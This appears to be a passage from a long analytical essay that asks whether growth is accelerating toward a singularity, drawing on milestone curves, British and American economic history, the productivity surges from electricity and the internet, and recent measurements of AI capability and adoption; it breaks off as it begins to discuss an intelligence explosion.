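We know more about recent events than about distant ones, and this alone can make history seem to accelerate. Suppose a historian's sources get thinner the further back she looks, so she lists events from 8,000, 4,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 500 years before her own time. The gap after each event is half the time between that event and her own time. Her list therefore fits Korotayev's kind of hyperbola exactly, and the hyperbola becomes infinite on the day she writes, whether she lives in 1500 or 2026.

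Modis raised this objection himself. A woman had told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either. He replied that a few supremely important events will probably stay important. His forecasts also depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period recent enough that historians are unlikely to have forgotten a major one.

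Another problem with the second reply is that the bell curve has three adjustable constants, so six points are a weak test of it. The result also depends heavily on how Modis groups events. He treats nuclear energy, the structure of DNA and the transistor as one milestone. If he counted the first atomic bombs (1945) and the structure of DNA (1953) separately, the gap between them would be eight years, by far the shortest in the list, and the peak of complexity would move to the middle of the 20th century. He tries to limit such choices by combining several people's lists, but he drew up one of them with a colleague and edited another that ChatGPT supplied.

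Korotayev had many complaints about how Panov and Modis chose and dated their milestones. He took their lists seriously only after seeing that the two men had produced nearly the same curve from entirely different sources. The different sources rule out copying, but both men could still have shared a bias. Both compiled their lists around 2000, and because older events are remembered less well, each list would form a hyperbola that ends near the present. Population figures are better evidence for acceleration because nobody picks them for their importance, though before 1700 they are mostly guesswork.

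### What could follow an inflection

If these writers are right about the inflection, the world afterwards could still take several forms. David LePoire's *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* lists utopia, chaos, slowing down and collapse. The title refers to early nuclear experiments in which scientists brought two pieces of plutonium as close together as they dared, twice fatally. LePoire thinks society may be running a similar experiment by letting technology accelerate for as long as it can.

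The path LePoire explores most is a slowdown in which progress continues and life becomes less stressful. An S-curve is only halfway up at its inflection point, so as much growth lies ahead as behind. But because change would be slower, people's skills would stay useful for longer, engineers could test products properly before millions of people relied on them, and governments would have time to deal with the side effects of older technologies. LePoire compares this to annealing, with heat standing for the rate of change. A metalworker heats a metal and lets it cool slowly, which gives the atoms time to settle into a more orderly arrangement and removes many of the defects.

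LePoire also asks what determines when the inflection comes. Without coal and oil, he thinks, technology would probably have slowed down before reaching today's level, because wood was getting scarce in the 19th century and nothing else was as cheap. If the world had adopted safe and abundant nuclear power after the Second World War, acceleration might have continued longer. That assumes energy is the limit. If the limit is how fast society can absorb new technology, cheap energy would have made the slowdown more comfortable without postponing it. LePoire doesn't settle which limit applies. The difference matters because a better energy source can raise an energy limit within decades, but nobody knows how to make institutions adapt ten times faster.

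### New curves and assumed ceilings

Even if every technology follows an S-curve, technology as a whole may not. Engineers replaced vacuum tubes with transistors, and single transistors with integrated circuits, as each older device approached its limits. A series of S-curves can add up to exponential growth as long as each new curve starts in time and climbs high enough. Platt's forecast about computers failed because he mistook the top of one curve for the top of the whole series.

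LePoire's work on the history of physics suggests that new S-curves can keep coming and still form a larger S-curve. Topics such as Newtonian mechanics and quantum mechanics each developed along a logistic curve, and so did the whole series of topics, which moved fastest in the early to mid-20th century. So far physics fits this pattern better than computing does, but neither case shows how technology as a whole will develop.

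A logistic curve has a ceiling by definition, so fitting one can't show that a ceiling exists. Modis acknowledges that the decline in complexity that he predicts is "a direct consequence" of his choice of curve. He chose it by analogy with physics. When someone pours cream into coffee, the two layers are easy to describe at first. The swirls that form next are complicated, but once the cream has fully mixed, the cup is easy to describe again. Disorder, or entropy, rises the whole time, while complexity rises and then falls.

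The analogy applies to closed systems such as the cup. Human society gets energy from outside, mainly from the sun, and Modis himself describes the world of his milestones as an open system. The laws of physics imply that growth must end eventually, but not that we are near the middle of the curve, which is the claim in dispute.

### Why a ceiling is hard to see from below

The ceiling is hard to locate early, even if growth is known to be logistic. The logistic equation given earlier implies a percentage growth rate of g = r(1 − A/K), where r is the initial rate, A is the current level and K is the ceiling. The time until growth is steepest is ln((K − A)/A)/r. Times in the table are in units of the initial doubling time.

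| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate compared with the start | Time until the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 6.6 doubling times |
| 10% | 90% | 3.2 doubling times |
| 50% | 50% | none |

When a logistic S-curve reaches 10% of its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by only a tenth, which is easy to miss in noisy data. Yet the midpoint is about three doubling times away. A ceiling ten times higher would delay the midpoint by just over three more doubling times.

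Solving the equation for the ceiling gives

K = A/(1 − g/r).

If growth is running at 95% of its initial rate, the ceiling is 20 times the current level. If that measurement could be off by four percentage points either way, the ceiling could be anywhere from about 11 times the current level (at 91%) to 100 times (at 99%). With an error of slightly more than five points, the data would be compatible with no ceiling.

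### Looking for a bend in AI

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) claims to find an S-curve in AI progress. The paper uses data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on tasks of different lengths. A system's "time horizon" is the length of task it can complete half of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. METR fits an exponential to these horizons. The paper instead splits the systems' ability into a base component and a reasoning component and fits an S-curve to each. In the paper's fit, the base component passed its inflection point just after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The paper predicts that the reasoning component will pass its own inflection point in the near future and that overall ability will then level off.

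On this account, AI had moved from one S-curve to another before anyone fitted the model. The predicted plateau depends on the assumption that nobody will add a third component. Platt was wrong to make the same assumption about computers, but it may be correct here.

METR's chart can't show whether AI progress is following an S-curve. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had a time horizon of about four minutes. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, has an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours. But METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model starts to fail, METR needs enough tasks that are too hard for it. Without them, a model with a horizon of 20 hours may look much like one with a horizon of 200.

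The statistics add more uncertainty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-estimates the horizons from METR's public data and finds that one alternative model predicts the systems' successes better than the standard method. Any bend in the trend would appear first among the newest systems, where both the tasks and the estimates are weakest.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is less affected by this problem because the research institute Epoch AI calculates it from many benchmarks of different difficulty and can add harder tests as models master the old ones. In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that the top score had grown by 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, used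 data up to December 2025 and found a rate of about 15. The index therefore shows no bend as of autumn 2026. This is some evidence against the plateau that the February paper predicted, although the paper's phrase "the near future" could also cover a later plateau.

These figures are very weak evidence of where a ceiling might be. Even on the generous assumption that each point on the index stands for the same percentage gain in some underlying ability, a fall from 15 to 14 points a year would put the ceiling at 15 times the current level, while a rise from 15 to 16 would give no sign of a ceiling. The three figures cover different periods and differ by no more than one might expect from chance and Epoch AI's revisions.

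If growth is logistic, a steady trend can show that ability is still well below its ceiling. When the growth rate has fallen by no more than a tenth, ability is at no more than a tenth of its ceiling. Even so, fast progress may not last long. METR's January 2026 estimate of the doubling time for its horizons was 89 days, and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives about four months for a stricter version. At those speeds, ability would rise from a tenth to half of its ceiling in about three doubling times, or roughly a year.

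A visible bend in the curve would be ambiguous too. Scores could rise more slowly for a year because companies delayed their releases, the benchmarks ran out of hard questions, or one method was exhausted before the next was ready. We couldn't tell these apart from a real ceiling by the shape of the curve alone. We would need to know what is holding progress back, for example how much more efficient AI software could still become.

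## Industrialisation as a singularity already past

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi writes that the singularity was the Industrial Revolution, or the long nineteenth century, and that "it was over by the close of 1918". A past singularity would be useful to study, because a bend in a curve is easier to recognise long after it has happened.

In a short blog post that he calls a "semi-crank pet notion", Shalizi argues that industrialisation already had the features people expect of a future singularity. Technology grew exponentially, in directions that even geniuses failed to predict. Human life changed so much that people became disoriented, and they embraced a fusion with machines. Old limits of space and time disappeared. In 1865, for example, news took more than a week to cross the Atlantic by ship, and a year later a telegraph cable carried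 it in minutes. Shalizi's most original claim is that markets and bureaucracies are already the vast, inhuman systems of information processing and control that many people expect superintelligent machines to become. They aren't intelligent in the way we are, but they keep drawing in more of the world.

The economist J. W. Mason, in *The Singularity Is Over*, agreed with almost every word, adding that technological innovation had been slower over the past half-century than in any earlier 50-year period since the end of the 18th century. DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, also accepted the idea but divided the change into two stages. The British Industrial Revolution opened up the possibilities between 1750 and 1870, and between 1870 and 2010 the patterns emerged that the human world is likely to grow into. He argued that before 1800 the economy changed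 so little over a century that historians could treat it as the backdrop to politics and war.

Shalizi's list is better evidence that a singularity happened than that it ended. Markets and bureaucracies kept growing after 1918, and technology remained hard to predict. Antibiotics, nuclear weapons and computers all came later, and Platt was still badly wrong about computers in 1965. If anything had ended by 1918, the change should be visible in the growth figures.

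### Growth before, during and after

*British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry, 2022) brings together estimates of output per head going back to the Domesday survey of 1086. The figures cover England until 1700, Great Britain until 1870 and the United Kingdom after that.

| Period | Annual growth of output per head | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1086–1700 | 0.13% | 530 years |
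| 1700–1750s | 0.19% | 365 years |
| 1750s–1800s | 0.44% | 158 years |
| 1800s–1850s | 0.74% | 94 years |
| 1870–1913 | 0.8% | 87 years |
| 1913–1929 | 0.2% | 350 years |
| 1929–1950 | 1.4% | 50 years |
| 1950–1973 | 2.4% | 29 years |
| 1973–1995 | 1.7% | 41 years |
| 1995–2007 | 2.4% | 29 years |
| 2007–2018 | 0.3% | 230 years |

Growth accelerated over two centuries and was still relatively slow during the classic Industrial Revolution. Output per head rose about 2.3-fold in the 170 years from 1700 to 1870, compared with 3.3-fold in the 57 years from 1950 to 2007.

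The transition may have begun even earlier. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, in *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025), estimate that English productivity didn't grow before 1600, then grew by 2% a decade until 1800 and by 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860.

At least twice before the early 19th century, output per head grew as fast as it did then, at about 0.8% a year in the half-century after the Black Death and again in the late 17th century. Both times the population was shrinking, so each survivor had more land to work. Between the 1800s and the 1850s, output per head rose even though the population grew by 1.3% a year. Broadberry also points out that Britain had fewer and milder spells of shrinking output than other countries. Italy and Spain had growth spurts too, but lost much of what they gained. He thinks avoiding such losses did more for Britain's rise than growing faster did.

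British growth after 1900 is a poor guide to how fast new technology was advancing, because Britain could by then copy the United States. Economists usually take the richest large economy as the frontier, where growth depends more on new ideas than on catching up. In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, Jones (2015) finds that American output per head grew by about 2% a year, from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014. For Western Europe and the United States together, growth was 0.15% a year from 1500 to 1820, 1.24% from 1820 to 1900 and 1.94% from 1900 to 2006.

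The date of the fastest growth depends on the measure, but every plausible date falls after 1918. In Britain, output per head grew fastest in 1950–1973 and 1995–2007. In the United States, the fastest long period in Jones's figures was 1950–1973, at 2.5% a year. In a column for VoxEU, the economist Robert Gordon treats Britain as the frontier until 1906 and the United States as the frontier after that, and puts the peak between 1928 and 1950.

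Mason's claim about innovation is no better supported. The usual proxy for innovation is total factor productivity, the part of output growth that remains after economists subtract the contributions of more work, education and capital. In Broadberry's figures for Britain, it grew by 0.3% a year between the 1690s and the 1830s, 0.1% between 1873 and 1913, and 0.6% between 1973 and 1995. Copying may account for some of Britain's later growth, but total factor productivity in the United States has also grown about as fast since 1970 as it did between 1890 and 1920. Productivity growth over the last half-century looks slow compared with the middle of the 20th century, but not compared with the 19th.

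The last row of the table is the best evidence that growth has fallen back. British output per head grew more slowly between 2007 and 2018 than in the second half of the 18th century. But that period began with a financial crisis, and growth recovered to new highs after a similar slump in 1913–1929. The American figures show no sign of a return to pre-industrial growth rates.

### When old trends became useful again

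An industrial singularity could still be over in one sense, even if growth stays fast, because a singularity ends when earlier trends become a reliable guide again.

Jones's figures allow a rough test of forecasts that extend past growth. Output per head in the West grew by 0.15% a year from 1500 to 1820. A forecaster in 1820 who extended that trend to 1900 would have predicted about $1,400, but the actual figure was $3,350. An American forecaster in 1929 who extended the growth rate since 1870 to 2007 would have been 30% too low. A forecaster in 1950 who extended the American growth rate since 1900 to 2007 would have been only about 5% too low.

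At the frontier, the growth rate had largely stopped changing by the mid-20th century. It took longer to stabilise in Britain, where extending the 1870–1913 trend to 2007 would have given less than half of the actual output per head.

By this test, Shalizi is right that the transition ended, though 1918 is somewhat early. But the trend that became reliable was about 13 times as fast as the one before 1820. Forecasters could also predict only how much richer people would become, and nobody in 1950 could have used national income data to predict specific inventions such as the smartphone.

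### What settled, and how long it took

Some of the upheaval did pass. The best-documented example is the slow growth of workers' wages in the first decades of industrialisation. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) names this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of the English working class in 1845.

| Period | Rise in output per worker | Rise in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
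| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

The worst years for British workers were 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63% a year but the average real wage didn't grow at all. Over the 120 years from 1780 to 1900, real wages rose by about 150% and output per worker by about 177%, so workers had made up most of the lost ground by 1900.

Allen explains both halves with one model. Output Y depends on labour L, capital K and land T, and technology A makes each worker more productive:

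Y = f(AL, K, T).

Capital grows through investment I and loses a share δ each year to wear and tear:

K_t = K_(t−1) + I_t − δK_(t−1).

Allen makes savings depend on income from property, whereas in the textbook version of this model, people save and invest a fixed share of all income. New technology raised the demand for capital, which was scarce, so most of the gains went to profits. The profit rate rose from about 10% in the late 18th century to over 20% in the mid-19th. Capitalists reinvested much of this income, and eventually there was enough capital for the new technology. From then on, wages rose along with output per worker.

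If Allen is right, the pause was part of how industrial growth worked, and it ended because of investment paid for by the high profits. Other historians blame bad luck. The Napoleonic Wars and poor harvests made food expensive in the early 19th century, and Britain's tariffs on grain kept it expensive until 1846. Allen's model reproduces the pause without these events, but a model fitted to one country's history can't rule them out. Gregory Clark disputes that there was a pause at all. He estimates that manual workers' incomes rose much more than output per head, though Allen finds both his wage and output figures unconvincing.

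Health in the cities took about as long to improve. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimate that life expectancy at birth in Britain's large provincial towns fell to about 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s, some ten years below the national average. It didn't clearly pass its 1820s level until the 1870s. Infant mortality took even longer to fall. In England and Wales, about 150 of every 1,000 babies died before their first birthday in the 1840s, and about as many still did in the 1890s, compared with about four today.

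The move out of farming is the clearest case of a change that is finished, because the share of workers on farms can't fall below zero. It began long before the factories. According to Broadberry, farming employed 58% of English workers in 1522 and 37% of British workers in 1759. Workers in other countries began leaving farming later, but did so faster.

| Share of workers in farming | Britain | United States | Germany |
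|---|---|---|---|
| About 1870 | 22.2% | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| About 1911 | 11.8% | 32.0% | 34.5% |
| 1950 | 5.1% | 11.0% | 24.3% |
| 1973 | 2.9% | 3.7% | 7.2% |
| 2005 | 1.4% | 1.5% | 2.1% |

In 1918 this shift was nearly complete in Britain and far from complete in Germany and the United States. Soon after it ended in Britain, another large shift began, from industry to services. Industry employed 46.5% of British workers in 1950 and 18.4% in 2005, by which time four in five worked in services.

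Political institutions took roughly a century to adapt. The Reform Act of 1832 left about four in five British men without a vote. Parliament extended the vote to more men in 1867 and 1884, to all men over 21 in 1918, and to women on the same terms in 1928. The state began to pay old-age pensions in 1909, introduced health and unemployment insurance in 1911 and set up the National Health Service in 1948. Britain spent less than 2% of its national income on such programmes in 1910, by Peter Lindert's estimate, and spends around a fifth today.

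Shalizi's date of 1918 fits the vote for men quite well, but it is 30 years too early for the welfare state. Both have since kept their basic form, through the fastest growth in British history and the stagnation after 2007. At least in this case, institutions settled before growth slowed down.

### A century that can't be repeated

Steady growth since 1870 could still be part of a single burst that hasn't finished. In *Creating the Twentieth Century* (2005), Vaclav Smil, who writes about the history of energy and technology, places the great break between 1867 and 1914. Within two generations, inventors produced practical dynamos, electric lights, steam turbines, petrol engines, cars, aeroplanes, radio and the synthetic ammonia on which modern fertiliser depends. Smil considers this the greatest discontinuity in the history of technology and thinks engineers spent much of the 20th century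 improving these inventions.

Smil's period ends at almost the same time as Shalizi's, which makes 1918 a defensible end date if "singularity" means a burst of fundamental inventions. But most people didn't own a car or have electric light in 1914, so most of the effect on daily life was still to come.

Gordon (2016), in *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, instead dates the revolution by its effects, from 1870 to 1970. In 1870, most Americans did hard manual work, lit their homes with flames and could expect to live to 45. A century later, many worked in air-conditioned buildings, had electric appliances and could expect to live to 72. American output per hour grew by 1.50% a year from 1890 to 1920, 2.82% from 1920 to 1970 and 1.62% from 1970 to 2014. Education and additional capital contributed about as much to growth in each period as in the others, so Gordon attributes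 the faster growth in the middle period to innovation.

He thinks the official figures understate how special these years were, because they leave out much of the value of running water, indoor bathrooms and longer lives. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimates that including the value of falling mortality triples the growth of American output per head between 1900 and 1950.

Many of these gains could happen only once. A family that has stopped carrying water from a well can't stop again, and a country that has prevented most infant deaths can't add decades to life expectancy by preventing the rest. New inventions can bring other gains, but Gordon argues that since 1970 they have mostly improved entertainment, communication and information processing. Progress in food, clothing, housing, transport and health has slowed.

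His forecast for 2015 to 2040 starts from output per hour, which grew by 1.38% a year in 1970–1994 and 2004–2015. He leaves out the decade in between because he regards its faster growth as a one-time boost from computers and the Internet. He expects slower progress in education to reduce the rate to 1.20%. He also expects an ageing population to work fewer hours per person, which leaves growth in output per person at 0.80%, compared with 2.11% from 1920 to 2014. After deductions for rising inequality and for the higher taxes or lower benefits needed to control public debt, he expects the disposable income of the median American to grow by only 0.3% a year.

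More radically, Gordon has also suggested in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012) that the rapid progress of the past 250 years might turn out to be "a unique episode in human history". His VoxEU column presents the idea that growth was a one-time event, centred on the years 1750 to 2050, as deliberately provocative. In that case, industrialisation would have raised the level of output without permanently raising its growth rate, which would return to almost zero.

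The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the special century. In his column, Gordon reports that frontier growth has fallen in every interval since 1950, but that finding depends on where the intervals begin and end. In Jones's figures, American growth fell from 2.5% a year in 1950–1973 to 1.8% in 1973–1995, then rose to 2.1% in 1995–2007. Gordon also denies that he thinks technological change is over.

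Even Gordon's forecast of 0.8% annual growth in output per head is fast by older standards. Britain grew at that rate between 1870 and 1913, near the height of its industrial power. At the 0.15% a year that was normal in the West before 1820, output per head would rise by 16% over a century. At 0.8% it would more than double, and at 2% it would rise sevenfold. So the mid-20th-century burst of growth could fade, as Gordon expects, and growth would still be several times as fast as before industrialisation.

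On current evidence, that higher growth rate is the lasting change. Hanson estimates that the industrial world economy doubles about every 15 years and treats industry as a separate growth mode. But American growth reached roughly 2% only about 150 years ago, whereas farming societies lasted for thousands of years. Jones also warns that a steady trend need not continue. Countries sustained this one partly by sending a growing share of their people into research, and that share can't grow forever.

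### Countries that industrialised later

A single end date also makes little sense for the world as a whole. A reader of Mason's post objected that the Industrial Revolution was still going on in places such as China. About 70% of Chinese workers farmed in 1978, a larger share than in England in 1381. Today less than a quarter of Chinese workers do. For a Chinese family, most of the change that Shalizi describes may have happened within one lifetime.

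DeLong makes the same point about the world. When he wrote in 2013, only about 10% of people lived in countries with an average income above $20,000 a year. He described most of the others as still on "the stairway to modernity" and expected the climb to take much of the 21st and 22nd centuries. His older textbook chapter, *The Reality of Economic Growth*, puts growth in world output per head at roughly 1% a year in the 19th century and 2% in the 20th. Much of this acceleration came from more countries industrialising, so it isn't all evidence of faster progress at the frontier.

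Latecomers can grow faster than the leaders because copying a technology is cheaper than inventing it. But in *Productivity trends from 1890 to 2012 in advanced countries*, Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2015) found that wars, financial crises and unsuitable institutions repeatedly interrupted this catching up in the 13 rich countries they studied. Japan's output per hour, for example, has stayed at about 70% of the American level since the 1990s.

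Even among rich countries, the largest surge in productivity came at different times. It followed the spread of electricity, the internal combustion engine and modern chemistry. The United States experienced it between the world wars, and Western Europe and Japan after 1945, when they rebuilt their industries with American technology.

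## Productivity surges from electricity and the internet

American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s, but their productivity didn't surge until the 1920s. Computers and the internet brought a smaller surge that lasted about eight years. These are the closest precedents for a shock that makes society richer once and then fades, although only the internet fits that description well.

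### Why factories gained so late

The economic historian Paul David (1990) used electricity to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the late 1980s. He wrote that an observer in 1900 could have remarked that dynamos, the generators of the day, were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". He pointed out that in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery.

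*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the shafts and belts that drove factories of that time. A steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. Machines had to stand in rows along the shafts, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

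At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else. In some textile mills, one motor drove more than a thousand looms. Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. Finally, they adopted unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts.

Unit drive brought most of the gain. In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, David and Wright (2003) explain that owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through the plant faster. They could also put up lighter, single-storey buildings, because the walls no longer had to support the shafts, and alter one department without stopping the others. But owners had little reason to scrap old factories that still worked, and electricity from power stations became cheap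 only after about 1914. Many firms didn't switch until they built new plants in the 1920s.

Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. The spread of motors roughly followed an S-curve, since a logistic curve through the shares for 1899 (5%) and 1919 (52%) reaches 83% in 1929. Homes were about a decade behind. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*, 78.7% of occupied homes had electric light in 1940.

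Devine's figures for factory output per hour show how abruptly the gains arrived.

| Period | Annual growth of output per hour in US factories |
|---|---|
| 1889–1899 | 1.4% |
| 1899–1909 | 1.3% |
| 1909–1919 | 1.1% |
| 1919–1929 | 5.6% |
| 1929–1937 | 2.0% |
| 1937–1948 | 1.6% |
| 1948–1953 | 3.4% |

By 1929, factory workers produced about 50% more per hour than they would have if growth had stayed at 1.3% a year, its rate over the previous three decades.

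Higher wages also contributed to the surge. The First World War and new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and real industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to save labour. Still, total factor productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing, which fits a common cause better than a series of separate inventions. Manufacturing productivity growth also sped up in Britain and Japan when they electrified, though their labour markets were different.

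Japan is a clear example of a level effect. David and Wright cite estimates that total factor productivity in Japanese manufacturing grew by 2.2% a year from 1908 to 1920, 4.3% in the 1920s, and 2.2% again from 1930 to 1938. The United States is a less clear example. Its factory output per hour grew by 2.1% a year between 1929 and 1953, well below the rate of the 1920s but well above the 1.3% of the years before 1919. David and Wright see the 1920s as the start of an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. The other inventions of Gordon's special century also contributed to that growth, but the American figures don't show growth returning to its old rate.

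### The internet boom

Output per hour in American business grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to 1995. In *The Recent Rise and Fall of Rapid Productivity Growth*, Fernald and Wang (2015) find that the rate more than doubled between 1995 and 2003 and then returned to about 1.5%.

Eight years of growth at 3% instead of 1.5% leave productivity 12% higher. Growth averaged 3.2% a year in official figures for the slightly longer period from 1995 to 2004, which would make the gain 16%. So, assuming growth would otherwise have stayed at 1.5%, the boom gave American workers a lasting productivity gain of roughly 12 to 16%. They reached each later level of productivity about eight to ten years early.

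The slowdown began too early for the 2008 financial crisis to have caused it. Fernald (2014), in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, dates the end of the boom to the last quarter of 2003, four years before the recession began. He also tested whether the housing bubble was to blame, and found that productivity growth slowed in construction, finance and natural resources but slowed even more in the other three-quarters of the economy, above all in industries that made information technology or used it heavily.

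The gains had reached these industries in stages. In the late 1990s, makers of information technology accounted for over half of growth in total factor productivity, despite being only 5% of the economy. Heavy users such as wholesalers gained most in the early 2000s. By then, retailers and others had already done much of their reorganising, and later improvements were smaller. Fernald describes the episode as "a drawn-out level effect".

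This description assumes that 1.5% is the normal rate. Before 1973, American productivity had grown about as fast as it did during the internet boom. If the post-war decades are taken as normal instead, the boom was a brief recovery from a long slump. Either way, the internet didn't sustain the faster growth.

### How a surge can end by itself

A productivity surge can end without anything going wrong. Let s be the share of the economy that has adopted a technology and reorganised around it, G the total gain once everyone has done so, and g the growth from all other sources. Output Y then follows

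ln Y = c + gt + Gs,

where c is a constant. If s rises along a logistic curve with rate r, the growth rate of output is

g + Gr·s(1 − s).

The second term is the surge, which peaks when half of the economy has adopted the technology.

Suppose the technology eventually raises output by 35% (G = 0.3) and adoption takes 20 years to go from 10% to 90%. The technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth at 10% adoption, 1.6 points at 50%, 0.6 points at 90% and less than 0.1 points at 99%. If adoption takes 50 years instead, the peak contribution is 0.7 points, but output still ends up 35% higher.

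Official statistics also count some of the gains late. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, describes this effect. For example, a firm might have 100 workers who each make one unit a year. Ten of them spend two years redesigning how the firm works. Statisticians count their hours but not the redesign, an asset that nobody sells, so measured productivity falls by 10%. Afterwards, the firm makes 130 units a year with the same 100 workers. Measured productivity jumps by 44%, from 0.9 to 1.3 units per worker, and then levels off, although the real improvement on the old way of working is 30%. The statistics first understate progress and then overstate it, and a graph of the error looks like a J.

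A dip in productivity doesn't prove that a payoff will follow, because a firm that wastes two years on a failed redesign records the same dip. David and Wright warned that the parallel with electricity couldn't guarantee a surge from computers, though they thought portable digital devices and better networks were among the best prospects for a broad, sustained surge in the early 21st century. The devices arrived, but by Fernald's dating the boom ended the year their essay appeared.

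### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the strongest current case that AI will follow these precedents. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still matter a great deal. They expect AI to change the economy only as fast as people and organisations can change, which they think will take decades.

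Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing a method from innovation, which is developing useful products with it, and from diffusion, in which people take up those products and adapt to them. A review on the legal site Jotwell applies their terms to law. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor think most progress in generative AI so far has been invention. In a slide presentation on their essay, Narayanan adds that tests of a model don't show whether products built on it are useful.

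In terms of the equation, they argue that r is small. Growth falls back afterwards only if G is also fixed. If AI offers one large improvement in how firms work, as unit drive did, growth falls back once firms have adopted it, but if AI keeps producing improvements, slow diffusion only delays growth.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified their thesis without abandoning it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) contrasts it with a worldview centred on superintelligence, and criticises people who accepted the thesis because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them. One product is very weak evidence about a process that takes decades, so an impressive new model can't refute the thesis either. Data on adoption and productivity are a better test.

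### Adoption and productivity so far

In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of firms, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (August 2026). On a logistic curve, that pace would take adoption from 10% to 90% in roughly 9 to 16 years, depending on how the figures were rounded. Factory electrification took about 29 years by the same calculation, so AI seems to be spreading about two or three times as fast as electric motors did. But a firm can count as a user if a few employees consult a chatbot, which is closer to using an electric motor to turn a factory's old shafts than to giving each machine its own motor.

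Other figures suggest that many firms are still at that stage. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies that reported any effect on profits stayed at 37%. Profits are an imperfect measure, because competition can force firms to pass the gains on to customers.

Software is a better test, since programmers adopted AI early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. More code helps little if people still have to decide what to build, check that it works and find users for it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of bottleneck. It may ease as firms reorganise, or persist because users already have most of the software they want.

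The national figures are harder to interpret. Output per hour in American business outside farming grew by 2.2% a year between late 2019 and the third quarter of 2026, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), a report on official data. Workers are now about 5% more productive than they would have been at the earlier rate. But almost half of the period since late 2019 had passed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so generative AI can't account for all of the faster growth.

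Growth hasn't sped up as adoption has risen, either. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), a Polish report on the same release, gives revised growth of 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025. In the year to the third quarter of 2026 it was 2.1%. The 3.6% in the Tribune's headline is one quarter's growth at an annual rate, and such figures vary a lot from quarter to quarter. In the third quarter of 2025 the equivalent figure was 4.9%, while growth over the full year was only 1.9%.

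Some of the recent productivity growth may have little to do with people using AI at work, since output per hour also rises when output grows and hiring stalls. The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (2026) reports that American employers added 584,000 jobs in 2025, down from 2.0 million in 2024. Economists attributed the slowdown partly to trade and immigration policies and partly to firms being unsure how many staff they would need.

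Fortune (2026) reports, however, that total factor productivity, which excludes the effect of extra equipment, has barely grown since a surge after the pandemic. In *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026) find no strong evidence of a new high-growth period in either labour productivity or total factor productivity. They are cautiously optimistic because the data were similarly mixed early in the 1990s boom, when labour productivity started to grow faster than total factor productivity around the middle of 1996. But that is only one earlier boom, and heavy investment in data centres could produce the same gap without a boom following.

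Most forecasts of AI's effect are well within the range of past surges. Private-sector economists mostly expect generative AI to add 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, according to a summary by the bank BMO. Anthropic, which sells AI models and has an interest in high estimates, lowered its own estimate from 1.8 points to between 1.0 and 1.2. If AI added that much for ten years, workers would be about 10 to 13% more productive than without it, roughly the same gain as from the internet.

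### Technologies that left invention to people

These precedents may be misleading because people still did the inventing with electricity and the internet, whereas AI might speed up the development of its own successors, as in I. J. Good's intelligence explosion.

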